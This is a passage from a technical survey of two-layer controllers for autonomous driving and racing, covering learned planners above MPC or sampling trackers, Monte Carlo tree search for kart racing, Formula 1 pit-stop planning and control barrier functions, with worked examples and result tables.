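The designer of a two-layer controller must decide which choices the slow layer makes, what it passes to the fast layer, and which of the two learns. An early paper, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016), splits driving into "desires", which a policy learns for comfort, and trajectory planning, which uses hard constraints for safety and involves no learning. Many later designs keep this division, but several of them soften the constraints.

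### Sorting the decisions

A decision suits the slow layer if its benefit comes seconds later, if frequent changes are undesirable, or if a discrete rule limits it. Lane choice usually meets all three conditions. The fast layer has to make any decision that cannot wait for the next plan. Suppose a planner runs once a second, and the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after a plan is complete. By the next plan, the gap has shrunk by 3 m and is closing at 6 m/s. The planner must leave a margin for this, or the tracker must keep the distance itself.

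Each hard constraint also needs a layer that enforces it explicitly, because training with penalties cannot rule out a violation. That layer can be an optimiser that treats the rule as a hard constraint, or software that removes illegal options from a learned planner's list, as in the highway policy of Yan and colleagues.

It therefore helps to name the layer responsible for each rule. An MPC tracker can enforce limits on track edges, grip and distances to other cars, because these depend on positions and speeds within its short horizon. It cannot enforce a lane-change limit unless it is given the number of changes remaining. A learned planner above the tracker will not enforce that limit either unless someone adds a count, and none of the learned planners described below has one.

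### What the planner hands down

The learned layer constrains the optimiser least when it supplies only a starting guess. *HOLO-MPPI* (Min, D'sa and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned policy to suggest a sequence of commands, and an optimiser then searches around that sequence.

Other planners adjust the objective that the lower layer minimises. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) let a policy choose the position and speed that an MPC aims for. In *Learning to Plan, Planning to Learn*, Hori, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) do something similar with an optimiser that uses random sampling. In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the policy picks one of nine ready-made controllers, each with its own target speed.

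The upper layer can give the lower layer a more specific command, such as a waypoint or a path. Thakkar and colleagues compute waypoints with a tree search. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (Studt and Schildbach, 2025) uses a policy to pick a target point inside an allowed region. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), one learned policy passes a short path to a second.

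One layer constrains the other most tightly when it passes on a fixed discrete value. Jardali and colleagues give their tracker a side to pass on, and Mallick and colleagues give theirs a sequence of gears. In *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, by Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026), a policy fixes a Formula 1 car's pit stops, and an MPC plans the car's energy use around them.

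If the planner's tactical choice is binding, the vehicle is more likely to carry it out, but the lower layer is also more likely to have no solution. Suppose a kart has used up its lane changes and the planner's instruction to the tracker is to stay in lane. If crossing the line adds a 2-point penalty but avoids a 3-point penalty for lost speed, the tracker crosses. A hard constraint keeps the kart in lane, but the tracker may then have no legal command left when a kart ahead stops suddenly.

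In the table, "with slack" marks softened constraints.

| Design | Planner | Tracker | Handed down | Enforced explicitly | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues | Tree search | Learned policy or optimiser | Waypoints | Racing rules, in the plan only | Simulated karts |
| Quirynen and colleagues | MIQP solver | MPC | Planned path | Traffic rules and distances, in the plan | Simulated traffic, small robot cars |
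| Jardali and colleagues | MIQP solver | MPC | Passing side | Vehicle limits and distances | Simulation, scaled cars |
| Mallick and colleagues | Learned | MPC | Gears | Engine and braking limits | Simulated road car |
| Reiter and colleagues (2022) | Learned | MPC | Target position and speed, sometimes weights | Actuator limits; track edge, grip and distances with slack | Simulated race cars |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | Learned | One of nine constrained optimisers | Target speed | Safety and vehicle constraints | Simulator with recorded traffic |
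| Studt and Schildbach | Learned | MPC | Target point | Acceleration and speed; distances with slack | Simulated pursuit game |
| Wüthrich and colleagues | Learned | MPC | Pit stops | Battery and fuel limits | Simulated Formula 1 race |
| Min and colleagues | Learned | Sampling optimiser | Starting guess | No safety rule; collisions are a cost | Simulated traffic |
| Hori and colleagues | Learned | Sampling optimiser | Cost settings | No safety rule; unsafe areas are a cost | Simulated racing, two other control tasks |
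| Jin and colleagues | Learned | Learned | Short path | No safety rule; a risk score triggers corrections | Simulated and recorded highway traffic |

### A learned goal under fixed constraints

The 2022 racing design of Reiter and colleagues, called HILEPP, solves a problem of this form at every step:

minimise L(X, U, a), with X and U inside the constraints,

where X is the planned motion, U the planned commands and a the policy's action. The action appears in the cost L but not in the constraints. If the policy asks for a position off the track, the MPC prefers a different path from among the admissible ones, but the set of admissible paths stays the same.

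The policy observes the curvature of the track ahead, its own car's motion and the opponents' relative positions. The basic version outputs a target sideways position and a target speed. A larger version also outputs two weights, which set how strongly the MPC tracks each target. The MPC plans 5 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s.

The predictions encode the convention that the following car carries more responsibility. A follower assumes that the leader will hold its speed, while a leader assumes that the follower will brake as hard as it can. The leader may therefore block, but it must leave the follower at least enough room to stop safely.

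Reiter and colleagues trained the policy for 500,000 steps on one-minute races against three slower cars, three faster cars or a mixture. The reward combined progress along the track with the number of opponents behind. HILEPP soon earned more reward than the same MPC with a fixed goal. A policy that issued the controls directly never matched that MPC's reward, even after an extensive search for good training settings. It still crashed, and it learned to drive slowly and concentrate on blocking. HILEPP needed about 7 ms per plan on average and less than 10 ms at worst, which would fit within a 20 ms period.

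Reiter and colleagues' formulation is weaker than a hard guarantee because the MPC may break the distance constraints for a very large penalty, although their experiments support the claim that the trajectories are safe relative to the model. Each plan must end at 15 m/s or less so that the next plan does not start from a state with no safe way out. Ending at a standstill would be safe in theory, and they acknowledge that the 15 m/s limit is only an approximation that works well in practice. They also assume that another controller follows every trajectory perfectly. The opponents in the tests used the same kind of MPC without strategy, so they were probably easy to predict.

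Li and colleagues show how a setting in the optimiser's objective can affect safety even when the constraints stay the same. Their nine controllers share one optimiser and differ in target speed, from 0 to 9 m/s. The researchers attribute the safety of the whole system to these controllers, and report that the optimiser becomes very aggressive when its target speed is too high, trying to pass slower cars whenever it finds a gap. A high target speed pushes the car towards the edge of its constraints, where a small error in predicting another driver is enough to cause a collision. The policy chooses the target speed to suit the traffic, so a badly trained policy could choose a dangerous one.

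### Where the safety and the speed come from

The comparison by Studt and Schildbach separates the effect of the constraints from the effect of splitting control between two layers. Two simulated predators hunt three faster prey on a round field with obstacles. In the two-layer design, the policy chooses a prey and a point within 10 m of it, and an MPC steers the predator towards that point while keeping it away from the obstacles and the other predator. In a second design, called shielding, the policy outputs accelerations and an MPC changes them as little as it can while meeting the same constraints. A third design has no MPC.

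The table gives results from the hardest setting, where any collision ended the hunt. The last row is an average over three settings.

| Result | Two layers | Shielding | No MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts that caught all the prey | 99.4% | 96.6% | 0.8% |
| Collisions per 1,000 hunts | 6 | 6 | 986 |
| Average steps to catch all the prey | 75 | 145 | – |
| Training steps to reach 80% of final reward | 2.3 million | 4.0 million | 7.1 million |

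The two designs with an MPC collided equally often, so the safety comes from the constraints. Dividing the task between the layers explains the faster learning and shorter hunts, since the policy no longer has to learn how to move. The six collisions are not surprising, because the MPC is allowed to violate its distance constraints for a penalty.

The result for the policy without an MPC makes it look weaker than it is. When collisions did not end the hunt, it caught all the prey in 81% of hunts with obstacles. The animals also move far more simply than cars, and none of the game's rules involves counting.

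### Optimisers that work by sampling

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) finds commands without gradients. It draws many random command sequences around a starting guess, simulates each one, and returns their weighted average, where a sequence with cost J has a weight proportional to e^(−J/λ). Min and colleagues use λ = 0.01, so a sequence whose cost is 0.05 higher than the best one's gets less than 1% of the best one's weight.

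Their policy chooses among five commands: keep going, speed up, slow down, move left and move right. A fixed formula converts these into steering and acceleration, and MPPI draws 1,000 sequences, each 1.6 s long, around the result. A collision or leaving the road adds 100 to the cost, so a sequence that collides has almost no influence if a lower-cost one exists. If all 1,000 collide, the optimiser still returns an average of them. It also never checks the average itself for collisions.

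In four kinds of simulated traffic, the combination of the policy and MPPI reached its goal without an accident in 68.0% of runs, compared with 64.9% for the policy alone, 57.8% for MPPI without a learned guess, and 56.2% for an end-to-end policy. The gain over the policy alone was small and varied by scene. Adding MPPI did not help at intersections (68.3% against 68.9% for the policy alone), and on roundabouts plain MPPI did better than the combination (56.0% against 50.7%). The end-to-end policy had the highest success rate on straight roads, at 97.5%, but only 17% on roundabouts. Planning took 169 ms, which is fast enough for 5 Hz but too slow for a tracker at 50 Hz.

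Hori and colleagues use MPPI to simulate the results of several actions proposed by the policy, but the car carries out only one. They reuse the simulated results of the others as extra training data and, in one version, phase this data out as the policy's value estimates become more certain. They report up to a 72% increase in success rate over existing approaches, but don't name the baseline.

The only match in their main results is a lunar-landing task with added danger zones, where one version of their method succeeded in 72% of runs. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, never succeeded, so the increase over it is 72 percentage points. The increase over SAC, another standard algorithm, which succeeded in 16% of runs, is 56 points.

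The racing results matter more here. They come from 50 runs per method.

| Method | Finished | Collided or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 24% | 76% |
| SAC alone | 30% | 50% |
| Policy and MPPI, no extra data | 14% | 86% |
| Policy and MPPI, extra data phased out | 84% | 16% |

The two-layer design without the extra data finished less often than either single policy, so splitting the work did not help by itself. Even the best version crashed or left the track in about one run in six, which would be far too often for a hard constraint.

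### Pit stops and the feasibility assumption

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that their controller satisfies its constraints. On each lap of a simulated Formula 1 race, it decides whether to stop for tyres, which of three tyre types to fit, and how much fuel and battery energy to use. They train one policy to make all these decisions. During the race, the policy and a model of the car predict the pit stops for the next several laps. A model predictive controller treats those stops as fixed and optimises only the energy use. The car carries out the first lap of the plan, then the controller plans again.

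The proof rests on an assumption about the problem:

for every permitted state x and every discrete choice d, some continuous input c keeps the next state f(x, c, d) permitted.

Suppose the MPC has a 15-lap plan that respects the limits. A lap later, it can drop the first lap and add one at the end that keeps the car in a safe final region. The new plan also respects the limits, provided the policy has not changed the pit stops. The first assumption ensures that such changes do not make the plan break the limits. The second is that the final region stays safe and reachable whatever stops the policy chooses. Under these assumptions, if the first plan is feasible, every later one is too, however badly the policy has learned.

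Both assumptions are reasonable here because only the battery and the fuel have limits. A car with an empty battery can stop drawing on it, whether or not it changes tyres. A badly timed stop loses time, but the model has no limit on race time or tyre wear. The guarantee does not cover rules about the stops themselves, such as Formula 1's requirement to use at least two tyre types in a dry race.

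| Method | Race time lost to the optimum | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer solver, offline | 0 s | 3.37 s |
| Policy alone | 1.17 s | 0.021 s |
| Policy and MPC, 5 laps ahead | 0.78 s | 0.013 s |
| Policy and MPC, 15 laps ahead | 0.10 s | 0.026 s |
| Policy and MPC, 40 laps ahead | 0.04 s | 0.069 s |

The policy alone chose the same pit stops as the exact solver, so all the time it lost came from how it used energy. For example, it recharged the battery on the lap after a stop and missed the energy available from braking into the pit lane. This is good evidence for letting a policy make discrete choices and an optimiser refine the continuous ones, but it comes from one race model in which the policy's discrete choices were already optimal.

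The decisions are also made far less often than steering commands. A lap takes roughly a minute and a half, or about 4,500 control periods at 50 Hz. Even the exact solver, which takes 3.4 s, would usually be fast enough for a decision due once a lap, so computing time is a weak reason for using learning here. The 15-lap version takes 26 ms, which would be too slow for steering commands due every 20 ms.

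The split made the controller easy to change. In one test the car came out of the pits behind a slower rival, whose wake slowed it by up to 0.5 s a lap. Wüthrich and colleagues added the gap between the cars to the MPC's model without retraining the policy. The car saved battery energy, overtook much earlier and finished 5.2 s ahead of the unmodified version. However, the model includes only the rival's slowing effect and has no constraint to prevent a collision.

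### Why a lane change can break the assumption

When other vehicles are obstacles, as on the road or in a race, the planner's discrete choice can leave the tracker with no safe command. Suppose the planner requires a car to move into the left lane within one second, while another car is alongside at the same speed. The car must first drop back one car length, about 5 m. Braking at 6 m/s² for t seconds drops it back 3t² metres relative to the other car. That is only 3 m after one second, so the tracker cannot complete the lane change safely in time. After two seconds it is 12 m, and the lane change may be feasible. If a close line of cars fills the left lane, even two seconds may not be enough.

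The order to stay in lane is not always feasible either. The kart that needs 19 m to stop and has an obstacle 15 m ahead must leave its lane or crash. If it has used up its lane changes, it can avoid the crash only by breaking the lane-change limit. The feasible choices therefore depend on the traffic at that moment, whereas in the pit-stop problem every choice is always feasible.

Wüthrich and colleagues note that their assumption can be restrictive, for example when a discrete choice disables an actuator that the car needs to stay within its limits. They suggest relaxing it by adding a safety filter that corrects unsafe commands. A lane choice in traffic has no equivalent of the backup gear that Mallick and colleagues use. The planner must therefore either check that a choice is feasible before passing it to the tracker, as a mixed-integer planner does approximately when it plans a path,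 or pass it in a form that the tracker can reject.

### Two learned layers

Jin and colleagues put a second learned policy in the lower layer. They argue that a fixed, rule-based tracker limits what learning can achieve because it may follow the planner's choice poorly when traffic changes. In their design, the upper policy normally acts once a second. It picks a target point by choosing the current lane or a neighbouring one and a distance ahead, and a smooth curve connects the car to that point. The lower policy steers and accelerates every 0.1 s. The two policies train together, and the upper policy's reward is the average of the lower policy's rewards, unless the car collides or leaves the road.

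Joint training creates a problem during lane changes. Once a car moving left crosses the line, it is already in its target lane. If the lower policy still received the command "left", that command would mean different things before and after the crossing. Jin and colleagues therefore recompute the path relative to the car at every short step, and the command changes to "keep lane" when the car crosses the line.

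In simulated highway traffic, the two-layer policy drove more smoothly than a single policy that issued all the commands. Its average steering angle was 0.013 rad, compared with 0.086, and its average acceleration was about a third as large. It was also faster, at 12.6 m/s compared with 8.9 m/s.

The safety mechanism scores the risk along the planned path from the distances to nearby vehicles. If the score passes a threshold, the upper policy switches to its best option below the threshold, or to the least risky one if every option is above it. The lower policy moves its command towards that of a cautious rule-based driver, but its learned value estimate determines how far. Neither step rules out a collision, because the car still acts when every option is above the threshold and the lower policy may keep its original command.

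The mechanism cut the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03%, but the slower single policy had a rate of 0.01%. Jin and colleagues do not define the rate. It cannot be a share of the 100 test drives, and if it is a share of the 0.1 s steps, 0.03% means more than one collision every six minutes of driving. A learned planner above a conventional steering controller had a rate of 0.33%, but that controller had no safety constraints. No design in the comparison had a constrained optimiser as its lower layer, so the results do not show whether a learned tracker drives better than MPC.

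## Building the tactical planner and the tracker

The tree search that Thakkar and colleagues run above their trackers counts every kart's lane changes and accounts for how the rival will respond. The overtaking controller that Jardali and colleagues published in 2026 does neither, but it can place the car more precisely during a pass.

### The race as a turn-based game

Thakkar and colleagues plan on a simplified version of the race. Checkpoints 10 to 15 m apart divide the track, and each checkpoint has one point per lane. The planner describes a kart by five values, which it updates only at checkpoints:

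- the lane;
- the speed band, for example 2 to 4 m/s;
- the count of recent lane changes;
- the tyre wear, also as a range;
- the time at which the kart arrives.

This game steps through checkpoints and computes when each kart reaches them, whereas a controller normally computes the car's position at each time step. This works because every kart has to pass every checkpoint in order. Using checkpoints also reduces a kart's position to a lane number.

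An action is a choice of lane and speed band for the next checkpoint. With three lanes and eight speed bands, a kart has 24 actions. The planner deletes an action before the search in any of these cases:

- It would take the lane-change count above L on a straight.
- The kart could not hold the target speed in the curve. Fresh tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 1.5 g, or 14.7 m/s², so the limit in a curve of 12 m radius is √(14.7 × 12) = 13.3 m/s. The planner represents each band by its middle value, so it deletes the 14–16 m/s band there. It also deletes the 12–14 m/s band once tyre wear has lowered the limit below 13 m/s.
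- The kart could not reach the target speed in the distance available. Accelerating from 11 to 15 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 13 m, which is too far if the checkpoints are 12 m apart.
- The kart would reach a lane at nearly the same time as another kart that has already chosen it. Thakkar and colleagues give 0.1 s as an example of too small a difference.

To estimate an arrival time, the planner assumes that the kart accelerates as hard as it can, holds the highest speed it can for as long as possible, and then brakes to the target speed. On a straight, the distance is the length of a straight line between the two lane points. In a curve, it is the average radius of the two lanes multiplied by the angle of the turn.

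At each checkpoint, the kart with the earliest arrival time chooses first, and the others see its choice. The collision test compares an action only with choices already made, so it rules out actions only for the later kart. The order of play therefore has the same effect as the "behind" condition in the gap rule.

### Three checkpoints by hand

Suppose two karts, Red and Blue, are on a long straight where L = 1. The straight has three lanes, each 3 m wide and numbered from the left, and its checkpoints are 12 m apart. Both karts are travelling at their top speed of 15 m/s. Red passes checkpoint 0 in lane 1 at time 0, and Blue passes it in lane 2 at 0.05 s. Neither has changed lanes yet.

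Red arrived first, so it chooses first for checkpoint 1. It moves to lane 2 to block Blue. The diagonal is √(3² + 12²) = 12.4 m long, so Red arrives at 0.825 s, and its count rises to 1. Blue now has these options, among others:

| Blue's action | Arrival | Gap to Red in the same lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, 14–16 m/s | 0.850 s | 0.025 s | deleted |
| Lane 2, 12–14 m/s | 0.872 s | 0.048 s | deleted |
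| Lane 2, 10–12 m/s | 0.939 s | 0.114 s | legal |
| Lane 3, 14–16 m/s | 0.875 s | – | legal, count becomes 1 |

Blue can stay behind Red only by slowing down sharply. Suppose it moves to lane 3 instead.

Red chooses first again for checkpoint 2. Moving to lane 1 or lane 3 would raise its count to 2, so the planner deletes every action in those lanes. Red stays in lane 2 and arrives at 1.625 s. Without the limit, Red could have moved to lane 3 and arrived at 1.649 s. Blue, due there at 1.675 s, would have been too close and had to brake or swerve a second time. Deleting Red's lane 3 actions gives Blue a fair attempt at passing.

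Blue has also used its one lane change, so both karts stay in their lanes up to checkpoint 3. Red arrives at 2.425 s and Blue at 2.475 s, so Blue is 0.75 m behind, almost alongside. If the track then bends to the right, Blue is on the inside.

At checkpoint 1, Blue could instead slow to the 10–12 m/s band and delay its move to lane 3 by one checkpoint. It would then reach checkpoint 3 at about 2.74 s, 0.32 s behind Red. Each kart's score is its own time at the last checkpoint minus its rival's, and lower is better. Moving at once scores 0.05 and waiting scores 0.32, so Blue moves at once.

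The example also shows two weaknesses. Blue could legally have moved from lane 2 to lane 1 while Red moved from lane 1 to lane 2. Their paths would cross halfway, with the karts only 0.05 s apart, but the planner would miss the collision because it checks only at checkpoints, where the karts are in different lanes. The tracker would have to avoid it.

The speed bands also introduce errors. The planner treats a kart at 12.1 m/s as travelling at 13 m/s, so over 12 m it can misjudge the arrival time by about 0.07 s, most of the 0.1 s collision margin. Narrower bands would reduce the error but add actions. Closer checkpoints would follow the track more faithfully but increase the number of possible games, and Thakkar and colleagues warn that the simple motion model may then be too crude to be useful.

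### Searching the game

The planner looks eight checkpoints ahead, or 80 to 120 m. Thakkar and colleagues compare this with 25 to 30 m for earlier racing controllers that solve a continuous game by MPC. With two karts each making eight choices from 24 actions, there are about 10²² possible games before any deletions.

Monte Carlo tree search explores only a small part of them. It builds a tree in which each branch is one kart's choice, and it repeats four steps:

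1. Follow the branches that have scored well so far, with some preference for those it has rarely tried.
2. Add one new action at the end.
3. Play the rest of the game quickly, often with random legal actions.
4. Record the final score and update the average of every branch on the way.

The search favours actions that are good for whichever kart's turn it is, Red's or Blue's, so a plan for Blue has to work against a rival acting in its own interest. The output is a lane and a target speed for the planning kart at each checkpoint, along with estimates of the rival's best replies. The planner repeats the search once a second from the latest positions. It takes the rival's starting time from the gap between the karts at the last checkpoint both have passed.

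The search can stop whenever its time is up. Stopping branch and bound early is less safe because it may not yet have found a whole-number plan. Only legal actions remain after the deletions, so an unfinished search may return a slow plan, but not one that breaks the rules of the simplified race, unless a kart has no legal action left. The randomness can also produce a misplaced waypoint. Thakkar and colleagues show one plan with a waypoint that looks out of place among its neighbours, and a good tracker should not follow such a waypoint exactly.

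### A learned tracker

Both trackers solve a reduced version of the race over a short horizon. The objective is to pass more checkpoints than the rival while staying close to the waypoints. The reduced version keeps the track edges and one minimum distance between karts as constraints. It drops the lane-change limit and the larger gap for followers because the plan already accounts for them.

The learned tracker is a policy with three hidden layers of 128 units. Besides what the other learned drivers observe, it receives the relative positions of the next few waypoints. Thakkar and colleagues trained it by self-play on small and large ovals, half of them clockwise and half anticlockwise, so that it met tight and wide turns in both directions. At every step it earns a reward for speed and another for heading towards the next checkpoint. At each checkpoint it earns more for arriving before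 the rival, for arriving early, and for hitting the target:

ω₁ / (1.3^|a − a′| × D) + ω₂ / 1.1^|v − v′|.

Here a and v are the kart's lane and speed, a′ and v′ are the targets, D is the distance in metres from the target point, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. A kart that passes 0.5 m from the point in the correct lane earns 2ω₁, and one that is 3 m away in the next lane earns 0.26ω₁. A speed error of 2 m/s reduces the speed term by only 17%. The formula therefore rewards position much more sharply than speed, and as printed it grows without limit as D approaches zero.

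Thakkar and colleagues still penalise collisions and illegal lane changes, but they weight these penalties much lower than the rest because following the waypoints already means obeying the rules. They keep the penalties in case another kart forces the driver far from the plan.

The lane-change penalty applies at every time step that a kart spends on a straight with its lane-change count above L. At 50 Hz, an illegal change with 2 s of straight left incurs 100 penalties, and one with 0.2 s left incurs 10. A second illegal change on the same straight adds no further penalty. Training therefore discourages early violations far more than late ones, although the incentive to block may be strongest just before a curve. A fixed penalty for each illegal change would remove both effects.

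### A tracker that solves a small game

The other tracker needs no training. It treats the next few moments as a linear-quadratic game, in which the karts' motion is linear and every cost is a squared quantity. It reduces each kart to four numbers (two for position, then speed and heading) and two commands (acceleration and yaw rate). Its cost for the planning kart is

ρ₁ × (distance to own waypoint)² + ρ₂ × (speed error)² + ρ₃ × (heading error)² − ρ₄ × (rival's distance to its waypoint)² − ρ₅ × (distance between the karts)².

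The minus signs reward the kart for delaying its rival and keeping away from it. Apart from these terms, the tracker has no constraints, not even one for the track edge.

A computer can solve such a game with a fixed amount of arithmetic, using the coupled Riccati equations. The calculation starts at the last step of the horizon, where each kart's best command is a linear function of the current state and the other kart's command. Solving both sets of equations together gives an equilibrium. Substituting the equilibrium commands into the costs gives a new quadratic cost for the step before, and the calculation moves back step by step to the present. A horizon of 0.06 s, or three control periods, requires solving three small sets of linear equations.

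The horizon is so short because the tracker linearises the kart's motion only once, around the starting state. The kart's forward movement depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading, and the tracker replaces this product with a linear approximation. It uses the same approximation for every step, so the error grows as the kart turns. Thakkar and colleagues regard the approximation as valid only for a very short time.

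They report that karts with this tracker could avoid collisions only by braking or accelerating, not by steering, and they attribute this to the short horizon. For example, suppose a kart is 3 m directly behind a rival and both are travelling at 15 m/s. Over three steps, full steering moves the kart about 1.8 cm sideways, while full braking opens the gap by only 0.7 cm. But the tracker's cost depends on the squared distance between the karts, which braking raises from 9 m² to about 9.04 m² and steering raises to only about 9.0003 m², because a sideways move hardly changes the distance to something straight ahead. By this measure, braking is more than a hundred times as useful. Steering around the rival would need perhaps 2 m of sideways movement, which takes about half a second at 1.5 g. That is almost nine times the horizon, so the tracker's plans end before steering would help.

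Subtracting a squared distance causes another problem, because it pushes the karts apart most strongly when they are far apart. At 10 m the push is ten times as strong as at 1 m, and it disappears as they touch, which is the opposite of what collision avoidance needs. Thakkar and colleagues compensated by giving collision avoidance a large weight, which made the karts concede many close battles. In the team-racing paper, they add that mixing positive and negative squared terms makes the cost function unreliable. They suggest linearising the motion again at each predicted step, which would allow a longer horizon.

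### Teams, racing lines and harder tyres

The same planner works for teams once the score includes the team-mate. With two karts per team, each kart minimises

t_own + ζ × t_mate − ((1 + ζ)/2) × (t_A + t_B),

where the t values are arrival times at the last checkpoint, A and B are the opponents, and ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the team-mate matters. Suppose a kart can slow down to block A. This costs the kart 0.3 s, costs A 0.4 s and lets the team-mate gain 0.2 s. The score changes by 0.1 − 0.4ζ, so a selfish kart (ζ = 0) does not block, and a kart with ζ above 0.25 does.

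The team-mates do not communicate. Each runs its own search and predicts the other's choices as part of the game. Having four karts instead of two would square the number of possible games, so the planner considers only opponents within a certain radius. The trackers ran at 15 to 50 Hz, depending on how many other karts were near. The learned tracker is also trained with rewards that team-mates share, using an algorithm that continues to credit a kart for its team's results after the kart has finished the race.

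Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023), in *Towards Optimal Head-to-head Autonomous Racing with Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, kept the turn-based game but changed how plans are scored. When they scored plans by arrival time, the search tended to choose lanes along the inside edge, which is shorter over the next few checkpoints but slower over a lap. They instead computed the fastest line around the track in advance and gave better scores to plans whose lanes stay close to it. However, the new score leaves out the rival's time, so neither kart gains by holding the other up.

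They also trained the tracker on a curriculum, which moves from easy conditions to hard ones. Their simulator models tyres that slide, which makes it hard for a policy to learn to drive fast. Training begins with tyres that can produce up to twice the real force and moves gradually to the real values between 500,000 and 1.5 million steps. A safety filter also corrects the policy's commands near walls, because the policy learns nothing more from a run once the kart gets stuck against one. The filter intervenes less as training goes on. Kalaria and colleagues describe the work as in progress and their experiments as incomplete.

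### Choosing a passing side

Jardali and colleagues use the planner only to decide on which side to pass each opponent. They describe positions by distance along the track and sideways distance from a reference line, and they predict that every opponent will hold its current speed. A small MIQP with one binary variable per opponent then chooses the sides and a rough sideways path.

Suppose the car has to pass two opponents, the first 1 m to the left of the racing line and the second, further along, 2 m to the right of it. The car must be at least 2.5 m to the side of each opponent when it draws level. To pass the first, it must therefore be at least 1.5 m right of the line if it passes on the right, or at least 3.5 m left if it passes on the left. For the second, it must be at least 4.5 m right of the line to pass on the right, or at least 0.5 m left to pass on the left. The cost is the sum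 of the squared distances from the line at the two passes plus the square of the sideways shift between them.

| First opponent | Second opponent | Car's best positions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass right | pass left | 1.5 m right, then 0.5 m left | 6.5 |
| pass left | pass left | 3.5 m left, then 1.75 m left | 18.4 |
| pass right | pass right | 2.25 m right, then 4.5 m right | 30.4 |
| pass left | pass right | 3.5 m left, then 4.5 m right | 96.5 |

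The planner chooses to go right and then left. If the track ended 4 m to the right of the line, the last two rows would have no solution. If the opponents were too close together for the car to shift 2 m sideways between them, passing both on the left would probably be best. The real program also has to make the path smooth enough for the car to follow.

The controller solves the program again only when something triggers an update, so the chosen side stays the same between updates. In a simulated run at the Laguna Seca circuit, the car passed one opponent on the right. The planner then solved the program again and sent the car to the left of the next two.

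The tracker is an MPC with a nonlinear model of the car, and it follows the planned path while respecting limits on steering, track position and sideways acceleration. It needs the planner to choose which side of an opponent to take, because a solver that improves a path gradually tends to stay on the side where the path started.

### The barrier condition

An ordinary distance constraint tells an MPC only that it must not get too close. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining distance. According to the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the function h is at least zero in the safe states, and in every safe state some command satisfies

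h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If the car starts in a safe state and applies such a command at every step, it stays safe, because a positive number multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the decay parameter, never becomes negative. At γ = 1 the condition becomes the ordinary constraint h(next) ≥ 0, and a smaller γ makes the car slow its approach earlier. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) introduced the idea of imposing this condition inside an MPC.

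Suppose h, the distance to the car ahead minus a required margin, is 20 m, and the controlled car is closing at 10 m/s. If it does not brake, h will be 19 m after the next 0.1 s step.

| γ | Smallest h allowed next | Highest closing speed allowed | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 m | 10 m/s | start braking now |
| 0.5 | 10 m | 100 m/s | nothing yet |

With γ = 0.05 the car is exactly at the limit. At h = 19 m, the highest allowed closing speed falls to 9.5 m/s, so the car has to slow down steadily as it approaches. With γ = 0.5 the limit doesn't fall to 10 m/s until h is 2 m, which is too late, because matching the other car's speed takes 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m at a braking rate of 6 m/s². An MPC with a large γ therefore needs a horizon long enough to cover the braking, here about 1.7 s. A small γ makes the car react earlier, which partly compensates for a short horizon,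 but it also keeps the car from getting close enough to overtake.

A small γ can also leave the optimiser without a solution. Suppose the car is closing at 15 m/s instead. With γ = 0.05, h must still be at least 19 m after the next step, but even full braking leaves it at 18.53 m. The condition therefore rules out every command, although full braking would be safe, since it matches the other car's speed within 18.75 m and 20 m remain.

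The gap alone therefore does not meet the definition, which requires a suitable command in every safe state. A car 10 cm outside the margin and closing at 15 m/s also counts as safe by distance, but no command can keep it out of the margin. A function that subtracts the braking distance from the gap comes closer to meeting the definition, because it reaches zero when the car can only just stop in time.

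*Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) treats this as a trade-off between safety and having a solution, and eases it with a slack variable on the decay rate. The optimiser may let h fall faster than γ allows, with a penalty, so whether a solution exists no longer depends on γ and the designer can choose a small γ for safety. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a related method, the optimal-decay barrier function, in which the optimiser chooses the decay rate together with the command and is penalised for moving the rate away from a reference value.

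Jardali and colleagues add slack to the whole condition:

(1 − γ) × h(now) − h(next) ≤ ε, with ε ≥ 0.

In the example at 15 m/s, the slack ε would be 0.47 m. The car is still outside the required margin, but the proof that it will stay there no longer applies. Unlike slack on the decay rate, ε can also let h fall below zero if its penalty is too small. Jardali and colleagues choose the penalties so that the optimiser reduces comfort before distance and uses slack only when it would otherwise have no solution. The guarantee holds only while every ε is zero. It also depends on accurate predictions of the other cars, because an opponent that brakes unexpectedly reduces h whatever the car does.

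### A policy that sets only γ

The best γ depends on the traffic and the track, so Jardali and colleagues use a learned policy to choose it at every control step. The policy observes the car's state, the opponents' relative positions, the shape of the track and the current safety margin. It outputs only a value of γ between 0.05 and 1 and does not directly control the steering or brakes. At γ = 1, the MPC still has an ordinary distance constraint, though a softened one. A badly trained policy can therefore make the car brake too late or leave the optimiser relying on slack, but it cannot remove the constraint.

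The reward consists of a penalty for a collision or for leaving the track and a bonus for each overtake. The usual way to combine two such goals is a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can miss sensible compromises. Suppose three policies score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Safety | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reckless | 0 | 1 |

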